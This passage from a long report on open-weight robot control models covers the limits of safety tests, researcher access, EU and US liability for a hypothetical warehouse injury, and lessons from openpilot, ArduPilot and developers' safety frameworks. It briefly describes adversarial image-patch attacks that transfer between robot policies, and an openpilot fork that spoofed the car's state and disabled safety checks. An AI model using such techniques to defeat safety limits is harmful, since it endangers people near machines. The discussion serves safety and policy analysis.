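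ASIMOV can't do the same for the policy that moves the arm, because that policy can't answer questions. A perfect score for the planner wouldn't show whether the arm misses the cup when someone moves the camera. A good score also tells us less about DeepMind's own planner, which *Gemini Robotics* describes as trained on examples of the same kind as ASIMOV's.

### Whether simulator results apply to working robots

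Most of these experiments took place in simulators, on models smaller or older than the best ones companies use today. Li and colleagues warn that safety results from simulation don't automatically hold for physical robots, which have noisy sensors, worn parts and communication delays. Studies of weak models may also exaggerate the dangers of stronger ones. In ForesightSafety-VLA, none of the four policies was fully safe, but the most capable was also the safest. Unsafe behaviour accounted for 28.8 per cent of its failures, compared with 54.4 per cent for ACT, a much simpler policy.

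Researchers can answer part of this objection with real robots. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) presents a low-cost physical benchmark that other laboratories can rebuild. It reports 2,430 trials of nine policies and a separate study in a reproduced set-up. *RedVLA* (2026) tests six models, including π0 and π0.5, by placing physical hazards in otherwise harmless scenes. It also examines whether the weaknesses it finds matter in the real world.

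The objection is also weaker for some robots than for others. A company building a product on GR00T N1.7 should take the LIBERO-MOR results seriously, because they come from the same base model. For a robot that runs Gemini Robotics, the results only suggest what to test.

### Whether published weaknesses help attackers

Attackers can read these papers too. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents attacks that alter a patch of an image and transfer from one VLA to another. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open policy and try it on a closed one, as researchers have done with chatbots. It is unknown whether this would work on Gemini Robotics.

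For now, physical conditions limit the danger. Li and colleagues note that much attack research alters digital images or prompts, whereas a real attacker would often have to put a printed patch or object in front of the robot's camera. The findings also help robot integrators. Fei and colleagues found that adding a wrist camera made policies much less sensitive to changes in the other camera's view, and integrators can use that result immediately. Keeping such results secret would leave them unaware of faults in their robots.

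Researchers have more reason to keep a working attack secret than a general weakness. They can warn the developer first and leave the trigger out of the paper. This protects hosted models better than open ones, since old copies of an open model may stay in use.

### Approved access for researchers

A developer could instead give selected researchers deep access and keep the weights from everyone else. Casper and colleagues discuss ways of doing this with little security risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a proposal to use secure hardware so that an outside evaluator could run tests without seeing the unencrypted weights. Such a system would have to be easy to set up, keep the model secret from the auditor, and keep the audit secret from the developer. It is not yet known whether one system can do all of this.

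Simpler arrangements would help. Some of DeepMind's testers could probably run a test like LIBERO-Plus on On-Device now. The main obstacle is a lack of independence, because the company chooses the testers and could turn away a critic. A second laboratory that wanted to check a surprising result would also need approval. An agreement that guaranteed the right to publish would solve part of this problem, but the company would still decide who could take part.

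How much access researchers need depends on what they want to learn. They need a reasonably capable open model to develop a method like SafeVLA, and π0.5 will remain available whatever Physical Intelligence does next. Only Google can give them the access to Gemini Robotics 2.5 that they need to find out how it fails around people.

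## Who is liable when a robot built on released weights causes injury

Outside researchers have shown that moving the camera can make an open robot policy fail badly. If such a failure injures someone, a court has to decide who pays. Several companies may be involved, because the company that publishes a model rarely builds the robot.

Suppose that in 2027 an integrator in Hamburg buys an industrial arm, downloads an open robot model and fine-tunes it on recordings of people packing boxes. The integrator sells the finished robot to a warehouse. A forklift later knocks a camera out of position, and the arm reaches for the wrong spot and breaks the wrist of a worker clearing a jam there.

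| Party | What it did | What it may owe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained and published the base weights | Compensation, if the weights count as a product, were defective and are not exempt |
| Fine-tuner (here also the integrator) | Changed the weights for box packing | Compensation as a manufacturer, if the change made the model unsafe |
| Integrator | Combined the arm, cameras and model and sold the result | A safe machine, and compensation for a defect in any part of it |
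| Robot maker | Supplied the arm and its low-level controller | Compensation, if either was defective |
| Employer | Ran the robot in its warehouse | A safe workplace, training and maintenance |

In Germany, as in most US states, a statutory insurance scheme pays the injured worker regardless of who was at fault, and in return she usually can't sue her employer. Any lawsuit would therefore be against the other companies.

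### What the worker can claim in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a defective robot injures a warehouse worker's wrist and crushes stock, the worker can claim for the injury, but the warehouse can't claim for the stock under the directive, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

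The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which left out products from that day itself, since the old rules cover only products from before 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) contains the correction, which the EU published in May 2026.

The Hamburg robot is new, so the integrator falls under the new rules, but the model's developer might not. π0 and GR00T N1.7 were online before December 2026. If a court goes by the date a developer first offered its model in the EU, claims against those two developers would fall under the 1985 rules. Lawyers never settled whether those rules treated software as a product.

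The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its explanatory recitals add that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Physical Intelligence's hosted service is therefore as much a product as a downloaded model, and keeping the weights private doesn't reduce a developer's liability.

The new directive's recitals list AI systems as an example of software and describe software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which fits a policy that moves a robot arm. A developer could still argue that a weights file is only a list of numbers, since the recitals exclude information, including "the mere source code of software", from what counts as a product. That argument looks weak given the recitals' treatment of AI systems, but no court seems to have ruled on weights under the new directive.

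The worker could claim the full amount from the integrator, which is liable for every component it builds in, or from the developer if the model itself was defective. The integrator couldn't pay her less on the grounds that the employer's forklift had moved the camera, because the directive allows a reduction only for the injured person's own fault, not for something a third party did.

The developer has a defence if the defect lay in the robot's design and not in the model. It would argue that a competent integrator would have fenced off the arm or made it stop when a camera moved. The worker could reply that a policy that keeps reaching after its view has changed is itself defective. She could cite the published tests in which π0 mostly failed after researchers moved the camera.

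Such research would also weaken the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer couldn't rely on its staff being unaware of the research.

### Proving that the model was at fault

The worker has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which would be hard for a model with billions of parameters. If she presents a plausible case, the directive lets the court order a company to disclose evidence, such as the robot's logs or the recordings used for fine-tuning. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If proving the defect is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, she only needs to show that a defect was likely for the court to presume it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of this difficulty,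 and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

Open weights would make the plaintiff's case easier. Her expert could download the base model and test it with the camera moved, without asking the developer. With Gemini Robotics, the expert would depend on what the court made Google disclose. Developers rarely mention that open release helps plaintiffs, perhaps because they could be sued themselves.

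A model card's warnings may not help the developer much. According to the recitals, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A clear warning could still show that the integrator used the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. NVIDIA would struggle to argue that warehouse use was unforeseeable, because it promoted GR00T N1.7 for material handling and packaging.

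### Whether NVIDIA or Physical Intelligence would be exempt

The directive does not apply to software that is free and open-source and is developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A robot model must meet both conditions to be exempt, and the best-known models may fail either one.

The recitals describe free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute it. Apache 2.0 fits this description, but the π0 weights also carry Google's use restrictions. NVIDIA's 2025 licence fits less well because it ends the rights of people who remove a guardrail, while its 2026 agreement is closer to the description. It is also unclear what counts as the source code of a model whose training data is private.

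On the second condition, the recitals treat supply as commercial when the developer receives a price in exchange, or personal data that it uses for anything other than improving security or compatibility. Uploading software to an open repository isn't commercial by itself. But a free product can still have "an economic or business character", such as when a company gives it away in a sponsoring campaign.

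NVIDIA probably wouldn't qualify, because it advertises GR00T for production use and sells the processors the model runs on. It could answer that it charges no price for GR00T and collects no personal data in exchange. But that reading would let any hardware company avoid liability for software it gives away to sell its hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the sponsoring example.

Physical Intelligence has a better case for claiming the exemption for π0, which it released as an experiment before it had settled on anything to sell. Its invitation to companies to ask about customised models weakens that case. New weights published now, alongside its paid service, would look more commercial. Octo, from a university-led team, is much closer to the kind of software the exemption was meant for.

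If the developer is exempt, the integrator can still be liable, because the recitals state that a manufacturer can be liable for defects in non-commercial open-source software it builds into its product. The worker does lose one possible defendant, which matters most if the integrator is a bankrupt start-up. She could still sue an exempt developer under national negligence law, but would have to show that it had been careless.

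### Fine-tuning by another company

Suppose instead that a specialist firm had fine-tuned the model and sold the new checkpoint to the integrator. Under the directive, a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's control over the change and then supplies it. Where product-safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

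Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's performance, but developers publish base models so that people will fine-tune them. NVIDIA could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen that someone would fine-tune GR00T to pack boxes. The specialist firm might therefore not count as having substantially modified GR00T, although the worker could still argue that the firm had developed its own product.

The meaning of "control" is also uncertain. A manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and can't avoid liability by showing that such a modification introduced the defect. An open licence expressly allows people to modify the model, so a literal reading could make NVIDIA liable for every fine-tuned copy of GR00T. On the similar question of integrating a component, the recitals support a narrower reading, because a manufacturer doesn't consent just by making the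 integration technically possible or by not forbidding it. A court would probably require more involvement than a general copyright licence.

Liability could also depend on how a company fine-tuned the model. A company that modifies a product is not liable for a defect in a part it didn't affect. If it trained only a small set of added weights, it could run the base model without them and try to show the same failure. If it retrained the whole network, it couldn't attribute the defect to an unchanged part, because there would be none.

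### EU safety rules before the accident

Product liability applies after someone is hurt, while other EU laws set requirements that companies must meet beforehand. Those requirements also affect the worker's claim, because a court presumes that a robot was defective if it did not meet a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

| EU law | What starts to apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
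| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Liability for new products, including software | After 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for new machines | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | All requirements for new products | 11 December 2027 |
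| AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Added requirements for high-risk AI in machines | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation on machinery* (2023) matters most for the Hamburg robot. It was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but the consultancy IBF Solutions lists a correction to 20 January. The manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine, including how its parts interact, foreseeable software updates and behaviour that changes as the machine becomes more autonomous. Here the manufacturer is the integrator, which makes the packing robot. If the warehouse later installed a different checkpoint that the integrator hadn't planned for and that required significant new protective measures, the warehouse would have to assess the robot again before using it.

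Most manufacturers can do this assessment themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, outside assessment is compulsory for a short list that includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A learned system that detects people and stops the arm might be on the list, but a policy that packs boxes wouldn't be, because it performs no safety function. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a model that stops learning before installation, as nearly every robot policy on the market does.

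The AI Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless somebody puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems or for certain other regulated purposes. It has lighter documentation duties for open general-purpose models, but these may not apply to a robot policy that outputs only movements. The European Commission's guidelines for identifying general-purpose models refer to the ability to generate language, images or video.

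The amendment of July 2026 has made these exemptions largely irrelevant to robots. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removes machinery from the Act's direct high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until the Commission does so, the existing machinery requirements still apply in full, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

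The transfer may leave out Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. The amending text, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lists the articles that the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules, and Article 25 isn't among them. Publishers of open components, other than general-purpose models, were already exempt from that duty, so the integrator in Hamburg would have had no right under it to ask the developer how the policy behaves when a camera moves.

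The Cyber Resilience Act would matter if someone had hacked the robot or hidden a backdoor in the checkpoint. Manufacturers must now send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The Act exempts non-commercial open-source software, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product must check that it doesn't make the product insecure. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a breach of the Act's essential requirements can influence whether a court finds the product defective.

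### The same accident in the United States

If the warehouse were in Ohio, the worker would sue mainly under state law. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law. It defines a product as tangible property, plus other things whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a wild mushroom guide as a product after two people who relied on it needed liver transplants, but it suggested that software which fails to work as designed might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm used to assess whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey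 law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

A robot policy should count as a product more easily than any of these, since nobody reads its output or decides whether to believe it. Releasing the weights for free may not protect the developer, because the Restatement covers companies that give products away to promote some other commercial activity, which fits NVIDIA better than a university.

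Under the Restatement, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. Publishing weights without any contact with the integrator is not substantial participation, but fine-tuning a model for a customer's robot might be. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim against Google proceed partly because the plaintiff alleged that Google had helped integrate its language model into the app. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed that decision.

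This rule could discourage developers from helping integrators make robots safe, because a company that only publishes weights has less legal exposure than one that also helps. Google DeepMind's work with its testers, or Physical Intelligence's with its hosted customers, may carry more legal risk than offering weights for anonymous download.

### What a licence can do against the worker

Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a company owes to an injured person. The same rule applies under the Restatement to injuries from new products. An "as is" clause can still stop the integrator from recovering its own losses, such as the cost of replacing the robot.

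NVIDIA's licences include an indemnity that requires the user to cover claims that injured people bring against NVIDIA. If the user is an integrator with no money or insurance, NVIDIA has to pay any damages it owes an injured worker and may get nothing back.

In the EU, the indemnity might also be open to challenge. The directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software company for defects in the software it supplied. According to the recitals, this is meant to support innovation by small firms, and NVIDIA is a large company. But the directive leaves most questions of repayment between companies to national law, so German and French courts could treat the clause differently.

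### GR00T-H and the rules for surgery

NVIDIA adapted GR00T N1.7 for surgical robots using 601 hours of recordings from seven robot platforms. The model card for the result, GR00T-H-N1.7, states that the model is "ready for commercial use" but is not intended for "clinical deployment, patient care, or medical decision-making".

Both statements can be true because the first is about the licence. A company may use GR00T-H in research it hopes to profit from, or in a product it sells to laboratories. But NVIDIA has no power to permit the company to operate on patients. In the United States, the company would generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a surgical robot. In the EU, it would have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, with clinical evidence for the whole device. The card leaves these requirements to the user, who must comply with "all applicable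 laws".

If a hospital's robot ran on GR00T-H and injured a patient, NVIDIA would have a better defence than in the warehouse example, because it had ruled out that use in writing. That defence is limited because the model's stated purpose is developing surgical policies, so NVIDIA can foresee that somebody will want to use one on a patient. A court would probably give the warning more weight if the robot's manufacturer had skipped the required approvals than if it had obtained them and told NVIDIA about its plans.

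### Whether the integrator should carry most of the liability

The argument for holding the integrator responsible is that it knows the site and can prevent the accident. The Machinery Regulation's recitals similarly leave conformity assessment to the manufacturer because it has "detailed knowledge of the design and production process".

Developers might also stop publishing weights if they had to insure against every robot that anyone builds with them. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1998. Some suppliers of materials and parts for medical implants had stopped selling to implant makers, so Congress protected these suppliers from many lawsuits.

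Critics reply that the integrator didn't design or produce the most important part, the model. The developer chose the training data, knows which tests the model failed, and may be the only company that can explain why. An integrator can do all the testing NVIDIA asks for in its model card and still miss a weakness the developer already saw.

European politicians are having a broader version of this argument. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people who sue over AI under national fault-based rules, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported on an October debate in the European Parliament, where Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as makers of other products are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the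 EU a full rulebook. In the same month, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member who supports new rules, how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain.

The Greens' comparison with ordinary manufacturers already largely holds for the worker in Hamburg, because the new Product Liability Directive covers software. A revived AI liability law would help her mainly if she had to sue an exempt developer for carelessness. It would do less for the integrator, who needed to know before the accident how moving a camera would affect the policy. A duty to publish known failures with the weights would help the integrator more directly. It would add little work for the developer, since it would cover only failures the developer had already found, and an integrator that ignored the list would struggle to blame the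 model after an accident.

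## What open driving and drone software shows

The Hamburg accident is invented because few people outside laboratories use downloaded robot policies yet. But open software has steered ordinary cars since 2016 and flown drones for almost twenty years, so there is evidence of what happened after its release, including fatal crashes and use in a war.

### The order to comma.ai

George Hotz, who became famous for unlocking the iPhone, founded the San Diego start-up Comma.ai. In September 2016 he presented the Comma One, a $999 kit that would steer certain Honda and Acura models and control their speed. Hotz compared it to having Tesla's Autopilot without buying a new car (Crowe, 2016, *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*).

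On 27 October the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered the company to provide information about the kit. The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) reported that the order contained fifteen questions and that late answers could bring a fine of $21,000 a day. NHTSA asked Hotz to delay the launch until he had replied, but not to cancel it. Fortune (2016) reported that NHTSA could also prohibit sales if it found the device defective. Hotz cancelled the product on 28 October.

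According to Hotz's account in VentureBeat, NHTSA was worried about the kit because it thought some drivers would very likely use it "in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose".

On 30 November comma.ai published the software, openpilot, under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. It also published plans for a smartphone-based device that anyone with a soldering iron could make. Korosec (2016) wrote in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* that the open release was meant to get around regulators and improve the software quickly. Within half a day, people were discussing how to adapt openpilot to older Teslas and the Ford Fusion. Hotz argued in *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit* (Webber, 2016) that the company wasn't selling a product and that publishing plans was "a whole lot more like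 free speech".

None of the robot developers appears to have released weights to avoid a regulator, but the case shows that an open release can do this, at least for a while. NHTSA had asked for safety information before a finished kit went on sale. The public then got much the same technology in a form that hobbyists had to assemble themselves, and the agency had no comment. NHTSA's order may still have reduced the risk, since far fewer people will assemble a device than buy one.

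Comma.ai later went back to selling hardware. Its current device, the comma four, costs $999, the same as the cancelled kit. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) named comma.ai among the companies that had to report crashes. For example, the company had one day after receiving notice to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

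### A learned driver behind hand-written limits

openpilot runs on a device behind the windscreen that watches the road through cameras and sends commands to the car's own electronics. It keeps the car in its lane and, on many models, also controls its speed. The person at the wheel must watch the road and be ready to take over.

In openpilot, a neural network does the driving. Comma.ai's 2026 release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, describe how the company first trained a large network on 2.5 million minutes of driving video to simulate roads, then trained a much smaller network, the driving policy, inside that simulation. openpilot is therefore more like π0 than like a conventional program, although it controls only one type of machine.

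The safety limits are separate from this network. Comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that a small processor called the panda sits between the device and the car. The panda passes on commands only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and stops passing them on as soon as the driver brakes. It also limits how sharply openpilot can steer. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, even the strongest permitted steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways, which is meant to give the driver time to react.

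A second camera watches the driver, and the software sounds an alert if they look distracted. CleanTechnica's *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack* (2018) reported that this feature arrived in July 2018, about twenty months after the code was released. The first version had a cruder safeguard. It asked the driver to take the wheel after six minutes and slowed the car if they didn't.

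Comma.ai tells users that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", so they may change the model freely if they leave the panda and the driver monitoring alone. openpi, the software for π0, has no equivalent and relies on whatever limits the robot already has. Robot developers could copy Comma.ai's arrangement by publishing a policy with a small, tested program that caps speed and force for each supported robot. Users could then retrain the policy without changing those limits.

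The panda can stop openpilot from jerking the wheel, but it can't make openpilot brake for an obstacle. Comma.ai reasons that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system with an attentive driver, though doing nothing can cause a crash if the car in front has stopped and the driver is looking at a phone.

### Five crashes

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and an estimated 30,000 comma.ai devices after five crashes. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) reported that the cars had run into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people between them, and four injured eleven others. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

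The agency has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but it has not determined the cause. A device can be on without controlling the car, as 杜咏芳 (2026) pointed out in the Chinese motoring press.

In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its lights flashing, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote that the Toyota was running FrogPilot, another developer's modified version of openpilot. That doesn't show that the modifications caused the crash. Comma.ai itself says stationary vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's performance, and it deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. This limit protects drivers from sudden braking but could make a collision with a parked car harder to avoid.

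NHTSA has also investigated crashes involving Tesla's and Ford's closed driver-assistance systems, and IT之家 noted that such systems have long struggled with stopped vehicles. The openpilot crashes are therefore poor evidence that publishing the code made it dangerous. Marketing may have contributed more. Lambert noted that NHTSA quoted comma.ai's promise of "hands free driving for the car you already have", although the company's fine print requires the driver to stay alert. NVIDIA's "factory-floor ready" slogan for GR00T N1.7 creates a similar risk.

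Comma.ai counts about 415 million miles driven. Three deaths over that distance would be 0.7 per 100 million miles, compared with roughly 1.2 for all US driving in 2024. This doesn't show that openpilot is safer than a human driver, because drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer deaths per mile, and correct many of the systems' mistakes. Some of the miles were also probably driven outside the United States, where NHTSA wouldn't count the deaths.

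The list of crashes may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on driver-assistance crashes warned that a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner reports it, and that companies with better data links report more crashes. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later. A developer who modifies openpilot would usually know even less than Ford. In the comma.ai investigation, NHTSA also relied on a consumer complaint and on asking the police.

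### What comma.ai does about unsafe versions

Anyone may publish a modified copy, or fork, of openpilot. Comma.ai asks fork developers not to disable or weaken the driver monitoring or the limits on steering and acceleration. If they change the panda's safety code, they must keep the full set of safety tests, pass all of them and stop using the openpilot name. Comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

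The MIT licence contains none of these conditions. Comma.ai can enforce them because it owns the trademark and runs the servers that store recordings of users' drives and let users view them. By default, openpilot also uploads driving data that comma.ai uses for training, though users can turn this off. Because comma.ai also sells the device and provides a service that people want, it gets information from its open release that Physical Intelligence doesn't get from π0.

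Some developers comply with comma.ai's safety policy, as sunnypilot does. Its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* adopts the policy for all official sunnypilot versions and warns that violators will lose access to both projects' channels. Other developers accept the ban, and the code for one such project, *Apilot*, remained online. The README for this fork for Hyundai and Kia cars says comma.ai has listed it as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring. The author also changed the panda code. The README warns users that comma.ai will ban their device if it uploads data, and that they are responsible for any accident.

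Comma.ai has apparently tried legal threats as well. In *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, an undated forum thread, the developer roxasthenobody98 posted what they said was a letter from the company's lawyers. Ford's steering system shut openpilot out after ten seconds, so the developer had made the car register that it was parking at low speed when it was on a motorway. They had also switched off checks in the panda, they said temporarily. The letter called this dangerous and demanded that they stop, but its firmest legal claim concerned comma.ai's trademarks. The developer removed the name and kept the code. The account is unconfirmed, but the outcome is what one would expect from the MIT licence.

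A robot developer could likewise reserve its name for versions that pass a safety test, and refuse hosted fine-tuning or support to anyone who removes the limits. Like a licence, these measures would mainly influence companies with a reputation to protect.

### Drone software in war

ArduPilot is an autopilot that hobbyists developed for model aircraft. It now also runs on helicopters, boats and ground vehicles, and people use it for mapping and farming. PX4, a similar project, began at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Both are mostly hand-written code that reads the vehicle's position and works out the motor commands needed to follow a route.

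On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airfields with small drones, in an operation called Spider's Web. The agency's footage showed ArduPilot in use. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the attack destroyed a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), the drones relied on ArduPilot to navigate and to continue along their paths autonomously.

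ArduPilot's creators hadn't planned for its use in Ukraine's drone strikes. Chris Anderson, one of them, wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." The Verge Today's *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes* quoted another, Jason Short: "I just wanted to make flying robots." PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, has chosen military work. His company Auterion, whose products build on PX4, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for attack drones.

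Neither project's licence forbids any of this. PX4 uses a permissive BSD licence. ArduPilot uses the GNU General Public License, which prevents people who pass the software on from adding their own restrictions. A project can ask its contributors not to help arm drones, much as six robot makers pledged not to arm their robots, but it can't control what other people do with their copies.

A licence that banned use in weapons would probably have changed little. Ukraine's security service said it had planned the operation for more than a year, and a state at war is unlikely to cancel an attack over a copyright licence. If Ukraine had complied, it could have used different software or written its own.

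Whether the attack was misuse is also debatable. Amanda Brock, head of the open technology organisation OpenUK, replied in its *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) that Russia would have used the planes to kill Ukrainians. Many people who oppose armed robots would agree with her. A licence clause against military use would treat Ukraine and Russia alike, and a clause that allowed only defence would leave the developer to decide who was defending.

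### Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the closest recent parallel to open robot policies because they are also large networks that turn camera images into movement. NVIDIA announced the first, Alpamayo 1, in January 2026, and Alpamayo 2 Edge followed later that year. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters and produces a path for the car along with a written explanation of its choice. NVIDIA published its weights for non-commercial use and its inference code under Apache 2.0. The company described the model as a building block for research, not a complete driving system, and warned that it had no automotive-grade validation.

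These terms resemble those of the early GR00T models, but a carmaker would have to satisfy vehicle-safety law before selling a car that used Alpamayo, whatever the licence allowed. NHTSA's 2021 order also named NVIDIA, so the company had to report crashes years before it published a driving model. It is less clear whether that duty would cover a car in which a third party had installed the weights.

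Alpamayo is less than a year old, so it is too early to know how such a release turns out. It shows that NVIDIA is willing to publish weights for a heavy, fast machine when other rules control who may put it on the road.

### Where the comparison with robots fails

| | openpilot | ArduPilot and PX4 | π0 and similar policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the movement | Neural network | Mostly hand-written code | Neural network |
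| Machines | Cars with suitable electronics | Mainly drones | Arms, humanoids and other robots |
| Who can intervene | Driver | Remote pilot, if there is one | Anyone near a stop button |
| Main rules | Vehicle safety and crash reporting | Aviation | Machinery rules at work, general product law at home |

ArduPilot is weak evidence that releasing a robot model's weights helps people find its faults. A programmer can read the code that makes a drone turn and correct a mistake in it, but nobody can do that with π0's weights. openpilot is a better guide because its developers can't read its driving network either. They put readable code around the network.

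That solution is harder to apply to robots. Comma.ai supports more than 350 car models, but they all have a steering wheel, a brake and a driver. Their factory electronics also already limit what outside commands can do. A force that is safe for an arm packing boxes could be dangerous for one feeding a patient, so somebody would have to write and test the limits for each robot, and often for each job.

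A robot arm on a bench can usually stop without hurting anyone, whereas a car that stops steering at motorway speed needs a driver to take over immediately. A humanoid on a staircase has less of this advantage because it can fall if its motors lose power.

Neither case provides much evidence about lone attackers. The reports on the five openpilot crashes don't suggest that any was deliberate, and a state carried out the best-known attack with ArduPilot. Drones are also better suited to attacks than robot arms, so the near-term risk from π0 is probably lower than ArduPilot's military use suggests. But that use is good evidence that developers can't predict the uses of general-purpose software, or prevent them with a licence.

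The biggest difference for home robots is that the authorities would probably learn less about accidents. NHTSA could connect five crashes because the law let it demand reports from comma.ai, and because police record serious road accidents. If a humanoid running a fine-tuned π0 knocked over a child, the family might complain to the shop, and the manufacturer might have to report a dangerous product. But probably nobody would have to record which checkpoint the robot was running, so five similar accidents with five different brands could look unrelated.

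## Whether developers' safety frameworks cover physical action

NHTSA began investigating openpilot almost ten years after comma.ai published the code, and only after people had died. The largest AI developers say they want to catch severe dangers before release, and have published frontier safety frameworks that explain how they plan to do so. In each framework, the developer names the dangers that worry it most and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to those dangers. It also describes how it will test for those abilities and what safeguards it will add if a model has them.

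OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how this works for biological weapons. The "High" threshold concerns how much a model helps novices, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests models on five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. It also checks whether a model can use tools, such as by ordering materials online. A group of company leaders reviews the results. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must add safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, before releasing it.

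Developers can change these promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. A danger that developers leave out of their frameworks may therefore be missing from the law as well.

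### What the current versions cover

Robot control is not among the named dangers in any of these four frameworks.

| Developer | Version | Named dangers | Robots or physical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No mention |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | In one biological threshold, a model "connected to tools and equipment" |
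| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "Robotics", as a field of research |
| Meta | 2, 8 April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Not one of the three areas |

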